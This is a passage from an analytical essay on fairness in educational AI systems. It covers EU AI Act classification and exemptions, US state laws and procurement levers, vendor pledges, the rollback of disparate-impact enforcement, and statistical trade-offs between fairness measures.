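| Admission and assignment | Software that evaluates applications, or assigns pupils to schools by address and siblings | A site that suggests degree courses to school pupils | Software that indexes and translates application files |
| Learning outcomes | A system that proposes marks for exams that count | A pronunciation coach | A calculator that averages a year's marks |
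| Level of education | A placement test; a classifier for special education | Analysis of national trends | A tool that drafts questions for a teacher's own assessment |
| Monitoring tests | Exam surveillance by face recognition and keystrokes | Plagiarism checks on homework | Identity checks before an exam |

The Commission reads the second use much more narrowly than its wording suggests. It lists only *summative* evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, and leaves out *formative* evaluation, which helps a student improve along the way. Adaptive systems that evaluate what a student has learned and adjust difficulty, tutors that give feedback and dashboards that track progress are all excluded, because they generally make no final decision about a student's path.

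On that reading, the Taipei tutor would not be high-risk. This result is questionable because a planning model can greatly affect a student without making a final decision. A tutor that keeps choosing slightly easy problems for five months may leave a student less prepared for the exam that does count. The classification also depends on how a product is used. If the teacher draws on an assistant's end-of-unit reports when setting grades, the Commission treats the assistant as high-risk.

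The draft is also inconsistent about steering. Its discussion of the third use includes systems that determine the most suitable next course, programme or training module for a student. So a model that picks the next module may be on the list, but one that picks the next exercise is not. Many planning models could fit either description.

Early warning systems probably fall outside as well. Predicting who will drop out is not admission, grading, placement or exam surveillance, and the draft explicitly excludes learning analytics platforms that show teachers students' engagement and progress. The closest high-risk example is a classifier that recommends placements and levels of support for students with special educational needs. Using risk tiers to decide which college students get a fixed package of support might come close to that, but giving advisors an ordinary list of names would not.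 Most of the Act may therefore not apply to the systems that fairness researchers have audited most thoroughly.

A system's classification depends on the purpose its provider intends for it. Giving a teacher the final say doesn't remove a system from the high-risk category, since the Commission treats human oversight as a duty for high-risk systems. Schools should be careful about using a product for a purpose its maker did not intend, because under the Act, a deployer that uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose takes on the duties of a provider. A school that used a general chatbot to mark final exams could become responsible for the technical documentation of a system it did not build.

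### The exemption for minor tasks

A provider can exempt a listed system if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a finished human activity, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment that someone else will make. The Commission wants all four conditions read narrowly. Sorting applications by the grade applied for counts as procedural, but ranking them doesn't. Giving an official the relevant rules counts as preparatory, but recommending an outcome in a particular case doesn't.

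The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their performance or behaviour. This limit matters a lot in education, where most listed systems exist to evaluate individual students. It is why the Commission denies the exemption to software that assigns pupils to schools by address and siblings, which might otherwise look like clerical work. Profiling alone does not put a system on the list, however. An early warning system that profiles students thoroughly can still fall outside the list, in which case it does not need the exemption.

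One of the draft's examples of an exempt system is hard to defend. An exam supervisor suspects that a student may be copying and uses an AI system, trained on known cheating, to check. The system analyses keystrokes and mouse movements and reports that the behaviour is consistent with misconduct. The Commission treats this as improving a finished human activity, but the system evaluates one student's behaviour, which looks like profiling by the Commission's own definition, and its report can start an investigation.

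The exemption is more useful when a school wants to examine its own staff's decisions. A tool that finds unusual patterns in past marking or admissions can qualify if a person reviews what it finds. A tool that also evaluated individual teachers would be profiling them and lose the exemption.

None of these examples is final. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the draft came more than three months late. The consultation on it closed on 23 July, according to the law firm Arendt, and the guidelines were still a draft in early December. Another firm, Slaughter and May, found no formal timetable for adopting them, only a plan to do so before the high-risk rules take effect. Even the final version will not be binding. The Court of Justice has final authority over how the Act is interpreted, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes. A provider of an adaptive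 tutor takes some risk if it relies on the narrow reading, given how the second use is worded.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 2026, moved the date for education to 2 December 2027, partly because the standards were not ready. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their providers substantially modify them later. However, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the systems are not modified.

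The delay makes the impact assessment less useful, because its purpose is to make a school think about who might be harmed before it starts using a system. Schools that buy a system in 2026 or 2027 will not have had to do the assessment first, and a school that has already trained its staff and moved its records will not find it easy to back out.

The Commission had also proposed to end the registration requirement for providers that exempt their own systems, but Lewis Silkin reports that this proposal failed. Providers must still document why they think a system is not high-risk, give that assessment to national authorities on request, and enter the system in the EU database, although the entry is now simpler. Keeping the registration requirement was important because an authority can hardly request the assessment of a system it has never heard of, and without the register a provider's mistaken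 judgement about its own product might never be discovered.

Since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) describes the transparency rules that took effect on 2 August 2026, meant to help people recognise when they are dealing with an AI. These rules cover school chatbots whether or not they are high-risk, but students can't tell from this disclosure whether a chatbot treats them differently from their classmates.

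### State laws in the United States

The United States has no equivalent federal law, and state laws vary. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, came closest to the European model and covered decisions about enrolment and educational opportunity. A college using a high-risk system would have had to assess the system's impact every year, tell applicants it was being used, give reasons for unfavourable decisions and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible. The appeal requirement goes further than the EU's Act. The legislature postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect, so the 2024 text is a useful example of what such a law can contain but may not describe what Colorado colleges must do now.

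California used privacy law to regulate automated decisions about admission, credentials, suspension and expulsion. Under rules its privacy agency adopted in 2025, businesses must, from 1 January 2027, give notice before they use such a system, explain its decisions on request and, in many cases, let people opt out. The rules apply only to larger for-profit businesses, which excludes public schools and most universities. They also apply only to systems that replace or nearly replace human judgement, so they would not cover an advisor's list of at-risk students.

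*Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them* (Knox, 2026) describes an Oklahoma law under which no AI tool may be the primary basis for a grade or for promoting or holding back a student. Educators must also review AI-generated content before it reaches a classroom. Knox, who used to work at the US Department of Education, says this goes further than most states' laws, which typically just tell agencies and districts to write their own rules.

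### Purchasing as a lever

A school district can refuse a contract without a new law. Staff at the Ontario college could not see how their platform chose its model, and the college would have had the most leverage to ask for that information before it signed.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026), a memo by J.B. Branch, proposes ways for states and the federal education department to control AI in schools through purchasing. States would set common conditions for buying AI, and high-risk systems would need an algorithmic impact assessment, a written study of whom a system might harm and how. Schools would monitor systems after purchase and respond to incidents. Branch would also ban or strictly limit analytics derived from predictive policing. To build capacity, state programmes would give districts technical help and hold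 vendors to account, and superintendents would receive training.

The memo's cases suggest why ordinary purchasing is not enough. Los Angeles contracted with a start-up that later misused student data. In Baltimore County, an AI security camera mistook a bag of chips for a gun. In separate work on government purchasing, the Federation of American Scientists found that agencies following a standard procurement process consider cost, the vendor's qualifications and compliance with existing rules. They may never ask whether the vendor has tested for bias or how the model reaches its decisions.

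Knox wants a stricter rule, under which no tool that teaches, assesses or tracks children could win a district contract until it passes a bias test. The test would be part of the privacy check that most districts already do before they buy a product. An evaluator would give the tool pieces of student work that differ only in the name and the signs of background and speech in the writing, and compare the responses. The evaluator would also look at which stereotypes the tool repeats and whose history it tells in full. A tool that failed either part would lose its eligibility.

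This proposal is attractive because a bad result has an automatic consequence, but the details would need work. Language models give varying answers to the same prompt, so one pair of essays is weak evidence. Common Sense Media used 50 prompts per group to find its gap in behaviour plans. The district would also have to decide how large a difference counts as failure, because with enough samples almost any tool will show some difference.

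The test also doesn't suit every product Knox wants to cover. An early warning system doesn't read essays, and changing the name on a record will not reveal that it misses older students. A district would have to run the system on its own past records before signing and compare the predictions with what happened. Vendors could reasonably agree to that as a condition of sale, but it takes more staff time than a privacy check.

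Purchasing power also depends on having an alternative. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that Google, the leading technology vendor in American schools, told districts they would lose access to its search engine if they opted out of its AI features. In the same week, 39 Democrats in Congress asked federal regulators to investigate. If Los Angeles, the country's second-largest district, has trouble refusing one product feature, a small rural district will have little success asking for error rates. This is a good argument for Branch's statewide conditions, since a vendor can ignore one district more easily than a whole state.

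### What vendors have promised

In September 2026, the American Federation of Teachers, the country's second-largest teachers' union, announced a set of contract terms for AI in schools. *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Microsoft accepted them a week after New York City announced a one-year moratorium on AI in its public schools. Anthropic has since accepted the terms too. According to Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet*, since 1 November any American district has been able to add the protections to its existing agreement without renegotiating. Keierleber reports that by early December, about two dozen of the country's roughly 13,000 districts had expressed interest.

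The terms are in the *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) from the National Academy for AI Instruction, a teacher-training body linked to the union. Much of the document concerns privacy, but it also includes several commitments on fairness. Vendors must test their products regularly across diverse groups of students. They may not deploy a tool that performs "materially worse" for students of colour, students with disabilities or English learners, unless they disclose the limitation and present a plan to fix it. They must also allow meaningful human review of decisions and give students, families and teachers a way to report bias.

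A vendor can therefore sell a tool with a known gap as long as the vendor discloses it. This may be a sensible compromise, because a ban on any gap would probably leave schools with nothing to buy. But the agreement doesn't define "materially worse", and it doesn't clearly require vendors to publish their fairness tests. The outside certificates in the agreement cover security, privacy and the management of AI, and none of them requires an auditor to compare results between groups of students.

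The privacy terms also make fairness harder to test. They bar vendors from using student data to train or benchmark a model, even with the names removed. That protects children from becoming unpaid test subjects, but it also stops a vendor from using its customers' records to check whether its tutor serves English learners less well than other students. The vendor has to rely on public data, synthetic data or separately authorised research, and simulated students are a poor guide to how much real ones learn.

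The strongest commitment requires each vendor to pay, within 12 months, for an independent, peer-reviewed study of how AI products used in schools perform for different groups. The academy or a university picks the researchers, and the vendor can't edit, delay or suppress the results. But only the academy and the union can enforce this commitment, so a district that never sees the study has no claim against the vendor.

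Districts have more power over the terms they write into their own contracts. If a vendor breaches those terms and doesn't fix the breach, the district can end the contract and seek damages. The academy can remove a vendor from the scheme and announce the removal, but it must first consult and give the vendor time to fix the problem. The vendor's commitment lasts two years unless both sides renew it.

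The agreement is also narrow, covering only generative AI that a company designs and markets mainly for education. It covers a classroom tutor but not general-purpose office software or early warning systems that only calculate scores, the kind of system in which researchers have measured the largest gaps between groups of students.

Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned for a moratorium, called the standards "a giant nothingburger" because they do too little about AI's effects on learning and well-being. That seems too harsh on the privacy terms, which a district can enforce in court, but reasonable on fairness. The union also doesn't regard the pledge as a substitute for law. Its president, Randi Weingarten, said at a briefing on the agreement that the union would "keep fighting" for federal and state governments to adopt legal standards (Education Week, 2026).

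### Who would read the disclosures

The most practical objection is that schools don't have the staff to read what vendors disclose. Branch's memo concedes that many districts can't evaluate a vendor's claims about its product or negotiate protection against bias. A principal who receives a long technical file just before term starts will probably sign whatever the vendor sent. The school could then be worse off, because the vendor can point to the file when something goes wrong.

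The EU's AI Act requires deployers to put competent people in charge of high-risk systems but doesn't fund them. The 2026 amendment also clarified that schools only have to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI. They don't have to guarantee that any particular person reaches a sufficient level.

Most schools don't need to read most disclosed documents, because thousands of schools may use the same essay-marking tool and one competent reader can examine it for all of them. That reader could be a state office of the kind Branch proposes, or a researcher or journalist with access to a public register. This is a reason to prefer public disclosure to confidential files that only the buyer can read, since those would require every buyer to have an expert.

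A central reader can't replace local analysis, though. The gaps at Centennial came from that college's own students, records and tiers, and another college using the same type of model could have quite different gaps. Someone has to analyse the local data, and a small district would probably need to share an analyst with its neighbours or get one from the state.

The district can still use the contract to require error rates for each group, and the name of the person at the company who is responsible for them, before the first payment. It could also reserve the right to end the contract if either is missing. Judging whether the rates are acceptable takes training, but any purchasing officer can tell when a vendor hasn't supplied them.

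## Two objections to comparing outcomes by group

A district that obtains error rates for each group still has to decide what a gap between them means. Those who favour audits and those who favour disclosure both assume that a large gap needs explaining. Some critics reject this assumption in the name of equal treatment, while others object from the opposite side that an arrangement can be unjust even when the rates are equal. Federal civil rights enforcement in American schools now follows the equal-treatment view, which has removed one of the main legal reasons for schools to run an audit.

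### Equal treatment under one rule

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against disparate impact, the legal idea that a neutral rule can discriminate through its unequal effects, even without intent to discriminate. The Department of Justice (2025) quotes the order's central principle, that the law guarantees "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes" and treats people as individuals, regardless of race.

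Part of the Department of Justice's argument is that disparate-impact liability pushes institutions into conduct that the Constitution forbids. For example, a school might apply the same written discipline rule to everyone and suspend more Black students than white ones. If the totals could get the school into trouble, the principal might go easier on some students because of their race. The Department adds that an institution can't know whether it has a disparity until it pays for an impact analysis, and that the racial categories in such an analysis are arbitrary. These objections also apply to what this field calls fairness audits, which are close to impact analyses of this kind.

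The worry about incentives is plausible, because the quickest way for a college to close a gap in its early warning system is to set a different cut-off for each group. The college would then treat two students with identical records differently because of their race, which many supporters of audits would also find hard to defend.

### How the federal rules changed

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including almost all public schools and most colleges. For decades, federal regulations under Title VI also barred neutral methods that had discriminatory effects. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that private individuals could not sue under those regulations, which left enforcement to federal agencies.

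The Department of Justice removed the disparate impact provisions from its regulations in December 2025, and the U.S. Department of Education announced on 23 July 2026 that it was doing the same. The Education Department's rule took effect the next day without the usual public comment period, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In August the department wrote to schools that the law prohibits "intentional discrimination, not unintentional disparate impact", Education Week (2026) reported.

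The departments then withdrew guidance, which explains how an agency interprets the law. The EDU Ledger's *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026) covers a first batch, on subjects such as English learners and racial harassment. Knott's *ED Rescinds ‘Outdated’ Guidance Docs* (2026) reports that the Education Department withdrew 118 more documents on 3 December, the oldest from 1979. These included the department's guidance on AI and discrimination, according to Klein's *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (2026).

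### What the AI guidance had asked of schools

The U.S. Department of Education's *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence* (November 2024) described 21 situations that could give the department's Office for Civil Rights reason to open an investigation, but it created no new law.

In one example, a high school buys software that predicts who will drop out. The inputs include attendance, discipline, whether the student has two parents at home, and whether the student belongs to a racial or ethnic minority. The software flags a large share of the school's Black and Hispanic students. An assistant principal then excludes all flagged students from college visits because he thinks the visits would be wasted on them. In another example, a boy with ADHD takes a timed adaptive test for a gifted programme. He gets distracted and answers slowly, so the test gives him easier questions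 and he scores below the cutoff, although his education plan entitles him to extra time.

The guidance asked fairly little of schools. In most of its 21 examples, somebody complains and an administrator defers to the software, so the main lesson is that schools should investigate complaints. Schools also had to honour students' accommodations, have knowledgeable staff review AI-drafted disability plans, and teach English learners effectively. None of the examples depends on a school having failed to run a statistical audit.

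The guidance also relied very little on disparate impact. To decide whether a school had treated students differently by race, the office asked whether the school had treated similar students of different races differently, whether it could give a legitimate reason, and whether that reason was a pretext. Intentionally treating students differently by race is still illegal, so a school that copied the assistant principal could still face an investigation. The withdrawal mainly takes away the worked examples, which is a loss for a principal who has never thought about how civil rights law applies to a risk score.

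In another example, a school uses software to decide how severely to punish students. The software was trained on data from years in which the school disciplined Black students more harshly than others. Race isn't an input, but the software gives Black students high scores. When parents complain, the principal tells them to trust the software because it doesn't use race. The 2024 guidance treated this as possible different treatment. It is harder to fit under the new rules, because an office that investigates only intentional discrimination would have to find someone who meant to discriminate, and there may be no such person.

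### Legal duties that remain

The 2026 rule covers race, colour and national origin. Other federal laws cover sex and disability. Disability law does not fit the idea of one rule for everyone, because schools have to meet the individual needs of students with disabilities, which often means treating them differently. The problem with the adaptive test was that it applied the same rule to the boy with ADHD as to his classmates. A parent in that position doesn't need to prove intent or compare groups.

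State law matters more than it did. In *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI*, Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026) point out that state civil rights laws and federal duties to retain data remain in force, and they expect court challenges to the new rule. A district in a state with its own disparate-impact law may need the same audit as before. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VI* adds that unequal outcomes still count as evidence in intentional discrimination cases.

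The Department of Justice accepts this last point. Its rule keeps a regulation under which institutions it funds should have racial and ethnic data available on who benefits from their programmes. Measuring a gap by race is therefore still lawful, and the legal risk comes from what a school does next. But Ma (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to limit fixes for systemic racism in schools* that the administration has threatened to punish schools for any consideration of race in their practices. A cautious district might choose not to calculate the figures, especially since a gap it has measured could later be used as evidence against it.

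### Replies to the equal-treatment view

Civil rights groups answer that discrimination is often not explicit. The literacy tests that kept Black Americans from voting until the 1960s were neutral on paper. Catherine Lhamon, who led the Office for Civil Rights under Presidents Obama and Biden, told Education Week (2026) that the government was "closing its eyes to some forms of discrimination". In *Civil Rights Groups Condemn Department of Education Final Rule* (2026), 60 civil rights and education organizations predict policies that disproportionately harm students by race.

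They also dispute the Education Department's claim that demographic data alone could establish a violation under the old standard. Disparate-impact law prohibits only *unjustified* gaps, as Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) explain in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. In the 1971 case that established the doctrine, a power company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most Black employees. The Supreme Court ruled against the company because the diploma had little to do with the job. If the job had required one, the gap would have been legal. The department may be right about how some investigators behaved, but that would be a reason to enforce the standard better.

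The equal-treatment view is weaker when applied to AI systems because they can discriminate without anyone intending it. A person who discriminates usually has some idea of what they are doing, but a model trained on past records can reproduce an old pattern of discrimination without anyone at the school or the vendor noticing. The quickest way to detect the pattern is to compare outcomes by group.

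### One threshold, two error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel make a statistical case against comparing error rates, and it does not depend on anyone's view of civil rights law. They ask what a sensible decision-maker would do with accurate predictions. Suppose an advising appointment costs the college $c$ and brings a benefit $b$, but only to a student who would otherwise not finish. If $r$ is the student's chance of not finishing, the appointment is worthwhile when

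$$r \cdot b > c, \quad \text{or} \quad r > \frac{c}{b}$$

If the benefit is twice the cost, the college should contact every student whose chance of not finishing is above 50%, regardless of the student's group.

Take two hypothetical groups of 100 students. Every student has either a 90% or a 40% chance of finishing. The system predicts each student's chance correctly and flags those with a 40% chance.

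| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% chance of finishing, not flagged | 80 | 40 |
| 40% chance of finishing, flagged | 20 | 60 |
| Finish | 80 | 60 |
| Do not finish | 20 | 40 |
| Missed (share of non-finishers not flagged) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| False alarms (share of finishers flagged) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |

The system misses struggling students four times as often in group A as in group B, and wrongly flags successful students four times as often in group B as in group A. Yet its probabilities are correct, and it gives the same treatment to any two students who have the same chance of finishing. The error rates differ only because the groups contain different mixtures of students.

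To close the gap, the college has to treat similar students differently. It could lower group A's miss rate to 10% by also flagging 60 of the group A students who have a 90% chance of finishing, but 54 of them would finish anyway. The cheaper option, which helps no student, is to raise group B's miss rate to 40% by removing the flag from 20 students, 12 of whom will not finish.

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) had described the same difficulty in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. "Infra-marginal" refers to people far from the cut-off, who affect a group's average but reveal little about whether the cut-off is fair. Corbett-Davies and Goel also found the effect in real data on criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, where Black defendants who would not reoffend were more likely to be above a 25% risk threshold for detention. They could equalize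 that error rate by making the scores for Black defendants much worse, reducing the AUC from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. Auditors who checked only this error rate would have preferred the worse scores.

### Where the single threshold fails

This argument shows that unequal error rates alone don't prove discrimination, though people often infer it from them. For instance, the miss rates by age at Centennial aren't enough to show that the college held older students to a different standard. But the argument works only if the predictions are trustworthy, and Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge ways they may not be.

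If staff write up students of some races more readily than others for the same misbehaviour, a score for "future infractions" overstates those students' risk, and a single threshold flags them at a lower actual risk than other students. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe the same problem in arrest records and say it has no easy solution.

The college may also have less information about some students. Suppose a group C finishes at the same rate as group A, 80%, but the college has no useful records on its 100 students. The system then gives each of them an 80% chance of finishing. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but the threshold flags none of the students and misses all 20 who leave. A bank could discriminate in much the same way by judging applicants only on their postal code and ignoring their income. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that inexperienced designers can produce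 this effect without malice by leaving out good predictors.

Their remedy is to use all the information that improves accuracy, including protected traits where necessary. In Broward County, women with a risk score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. A score that ignored sex therefore made women look more likely to reoffend than they were.

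The legal version of equal treatment, which requires officials to leave race out of the decision, conflicts here with the statistical version. Under the statistical version, people with the same risk should get the same decision, and sometimes the system can estimate that risk properly only by using race. A lawyer in the current administration would object to the dropout software in the withdrawn guidance because its inputs include minority status. Corbett-Davies and Goel would first ask whether that input made the predictions more accurate.

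A gap can be worth knowing about even when unfair treatment didn't cause it. The eight students the system missed in group A still got no help. The college can look for better information about them or make help cheaper. If a contact cost less than a tenth of its benefit, the college would contact everyone in both groups under the formula, and the gap in misses would disappear without separate rules for the two groups.

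### The structural objection

Structural critics want to know why help is so expensive or scarce. They also think audits set too low a standard. If the college replaced its system with one that predicted every outcome perfectly, both error rates would be zero in both groups. The system would pass the usual tests of equalized odds and calibration, even though twice as many students in group B would still leave without a qualification, perhaps because they came from worse schools or had to work nights.

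For *This is not a data problem*, McConvey and Guha (2024) spent four months at Centennial College in 2023 and interviewed 33 people, from students to vice presidents. They describe an ASP-HEI cycle (Algorithms, Student Data, and Power in Higher Education Institutions) that starts with financial pressure. Over a decade, public funding fell from 54% to 32% of the income of Ontario's colleges, and the province froze tuition for domestic students. A college under that pressure looks for ways to ration staff time, and using predictions is one way to do it.

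Using the predictions then changes how the college is run. Because the vendor's platform selects the algorithm automatically, analysts can improve the results only by adding more data, which gives the college a reason to collect more about its students. One employee said the inputs were "everything we can find". Managers increasingly expect decisions to be backed by data, and the data team belongs to the business division, so that division gains influence over teachers and student services. Teachers used to notice who was struggling and step in. The college now relies partly on a score for this, and it didn't involve teachers in designing the score. The college has more control but still too little money, so it looks for another saving and the cycle repeats.

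For new students, the strongest predictor was the combination of age, programme and the season in which they applied. The college decides which programmes to offer and when they start, so if students who begin in winter tend to struggle, it could change the winter intake. But the system triggered only interventions with individual students, and nobody on the data team had tried to find out why those factors mattered. A fairness audit that compared error rates would also have focused on the students rather than the college's decisions, because it treats the programme as a fact about the student.

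An audit also doesn't examine the purpose of a prediction. McConvey and Guha recall that a president of Mount St. Mary's University, in the United States, proposed using predictions to weed out students who were unlikely to graduate. A model used this way could have had the same error rates as one used to offer those students tutoring.

In *Algorithmic Realism* (2020), Ben Green and Salomé Viljoen call the underlying habit of thought algorithmic formalism, by analogy with legal formalism. Legal formalism is the belief that judges can reach sound decisions by applying rules without considering their social effects. An algorithmic formalist turns "who needs help?" into a prediction task, then judges the work by how well it predicts. The formalist ignores whatever falls outside the mathematics, such as the size of the advising budget. Adding a fairness constraint doesn't fix this, because the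 constraint is part of the same mathematics.

In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey and colleagues apply the cycle to audits themselves. They attribute the college's dependence on its vendor to the same financial pressure, which better statistical corrections will not remove.

### Replies to the structural objection

The study's interviews give good evidence about who controlled the data and who had no say, but weaker evidence about what happened to students, since only four of the 33 people interviewed were students and three were professors. McConvey and Guha suggest that students may change their behaviour to avoid a bad label, but Centennial's students didn't know the labels existed, so they could hardly have adapted to them. McConvey and Guha also argue that the system makes inequality worse, but they did not analyse the model or its data, so they have not measured this effect. They acknowledge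 that the cycle may not apply at other colleges. Comparing colleges under different financial pressure would help test whether poorer ones adopt more prediction and centralize more power.

A more practical reply is that the college has to act this term. It can't repair the province's high schools or restore its own funding by September, and it has a fixed number of advisors. Without predictions, it would allocate their time by staff judgement or to whoever asked first. Helping whoever asks first tends to favour confident students with free afternoons. Staff judgement can be biased too, and it leaves fewer records to check. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that officials can work to reduce differences between groups without calling a model unfair for detecting them accurately.

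That seems right as a defence of using some prediction, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the winter intake. The college could have changed that intake, and its own data gave it reason to. The need to ration help this year also doesn't justify failing every year to review how much help the college offers. A structural critic would want to know whether being flagged benefits students at all before worrying about who gets flagged.

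### What each side would accept as evidence

The dropout software in the 2024 guidance is a good test case because every side could find fault with it, though each would examine a different aspect of it.

To someone who believes in equal treatment under the law, the high share of Black and Hispanic students among those flagged is weak evidence of discrimination. Stronger evidence would be the software's use of minority status as an input, or a record that the school kept flagged Black students away from college visits while making exceptions for flagged white students. An email showing that the assistant principal chose the software to keep certain students out would be conclusive.

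Corbett-Davies and Goel would compare students with the same score. If only 45% of Black students with a predicted 60% chance of dropping out did so, compared with 60% of white students with that score, the software would be applying a harsher standard to Black students. Using a lower cut-off to flag Black students would also apply a harsher standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel would also ask whether the school had ignored information that could have separated the strong students from the weak ones, and whether its discipline records were reliable.

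Structural critics could find the school at fault even if all those checks found no problems. They would look at what the school did for flagged students, whether it asked why attendance was poor, and who decided that the college visits would have too few places for everyone. Here the school used a warning that students might need help as a reason to give them less, which would have been just as wrong if the software had made no errors.

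## When measures of fairness conflict or cannot be computed

A system whose predictions are generally accurate can still have different error rates for different groups. Even if the error rates are equal, the system may treat the groups differently by another reasonable standard, so an auditor who compares groups has to decide which standard takes priority. Sometimes the auditor cannot make the comparison because a group is too small or the college never recorded who belongs to it.

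### Equal error rates and unequal flags

Suppose an early warning system covers 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 700 of the men and 850 of the women will finish. It flags 10% of finishers and 70% of non-finishers in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds.

| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finish | 700 | 850 |
| Do not finish | 300 | 150 |
| Finishers flagged | 70 | 85 |
| Non-finishers flagged | 210 | 105 |
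| All flagged | 280 (28%) | 190 (19%) |
| Share of flags that are right | 75% | 55% |

The system fails statistical parity because it flags 28% of the men and 19% of the women. Flags are also less reliable for women, and advisors who notice this will have a reason to take women's flags less seriously.

The college could require that 75% of the flags for women be correct too. If the system still catches 105 of the 150 women who leave, it can then wrongly flag only 35, or 4%, of the women who finish, while it wrongly flags 10% of the men who finish. It can't meet the 75% requirement and also wrongly flag 10% of the women who finish, because those 85 wrong flags would require 255 correct ones and only 150 women leave.

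Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general rule. Let $p$ be the share of a group that does not finish, $v$ the share of flags that are right, $m$ the share of non-finishers the system misses, and $a$ the share of finishers it wrongly flags. Right flags make up $p(1-m)$ of the group, and there are $(1-v)/v$ wrong flags for each right one. Dividing by the share who finish gives

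$$a = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-v}{v} \cdot (1-m)$$

If two groups have the same $v$ and $m$ but a different $p$, then $a$ must also differ, unless the system never flags anyone wrongly. Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, it rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The vendor replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equally reliable ratings had to have unequal error rates.

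Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for probabilities, without any cut-off. They ask for calibration in each group, the same average score for finishers in both groups, and the same average score for non-finishers in both groups. Call those averages $y$ and $x$, and let $f$ be the share of a group that finishes. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to $f$, so

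$$f y + (1-f)x = f, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{x}{1-y} = \frac{f}{1-f}$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups, $f$ must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where every finisher scores 100% and everyone else scores 0%.

The conflict is mild when base rates are close. In Dang and colleagues' test data from the mathematics platform Eedi, girls answered 64.3% of questions correctly and boys 62.9%, so an auditor can require a model to nearly satisfy every measure. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a system can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. A college that cares about only one of the measures faces no conflict.

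These theorems don't make every gap unavoidable, either. Suppose the system caught only half of the women who leave and wrongly flagged 15% of those who finish. About 37% of women's flags would be right, and women would be worse off than men on all three measures. Differing base rates don't make that result necessary, so the college should look for a better model.

### Choosing a measure by what a flag does

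Mathematics can't determine which fairness measure should take priority. *A Mechanism-Based Planning Framework for Equitable and Merit-Preserving University Admissions* (2025) argues that institutions have to bring in a value judgement from outside the mathematics, and that fairness measures are mostly used to check results afterwards, not to guide admissions decisions. The best basis for choosing a measure is what happens to students after the system flags them.

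If flagged students are offered help, a student the system misses loses more than one it wrongly flags, so the auditor should first compare the share of non-finishers missed in each group. This share is the false positive rate, because "positive" here means "predicted to succeed". This priority assumes that the help is useful. Dutta warns that a risk label can lead staff to offer a student less support, and wants colleges to measure whether flags help or harm. If flags harm students, the auditor should treat a flag as a penalty and give more weight to false alarms.

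An admissions office that refuses places on the basis of the same prediction does the most harm when it rejects someone who would have finished. The most important measure is then the share of finishers whom the system wrongly flags. This is the false-alarm rate, which equals 100% minus the true positive rate. Chouldechova shows that when every flag carries the same penalty, the gap in expected harm between two groups' finishers is the penalty multiplied by the gap in their false-alarm rates. The college never learns whether the people it rejected would have finished, so it can calculate the rate only for people it admitted, or for past years in which it ignored the prediction.

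To measure errors in marking, an auditor can take essays to which careful human markers gave the same mark and calculate the average difference between that mark and the system's marks for each group. The differences should keep their plus and minus signs, because otherwise a system that marks one group two points too low and another two points too high will seem to treat them alike. A one-point error matters most near a pass mark, so the auditor should also count the students in each group whom the system wrongly put below it.

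### An American study of error rates by race

The error rates by race that Gándara and Anahideh summarized come from a study whose results read differently depending on the fairness measure used. *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2023; final version published in AERA Open in July 2024) used a federal survey of people who were in tenth grade in 2002. From 27 facts such as grades, family background and type of school, the researchers predicted which of the students who had attended a four-year college would earn a bachelor's degree. They trained four common types of model on 80% of the data, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 30 random splits. The models were correct about 77% of the time.

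The table gives the results for one of the four types, a random forest. The last row is a rough calculation from the other three.

| | Black | Hispanic | White | Asian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earned a degree | 56% | 63% | 72% | 73% |
| Graduates wrongly predicted to fail | 19% | 21% | 12% | 6% |
| Non-graduates wrongly predicted to succeed | 33% | 28% | 65% | 73% |
| Predictions of failure that were right | 74% | 66% | 53% | 63% |

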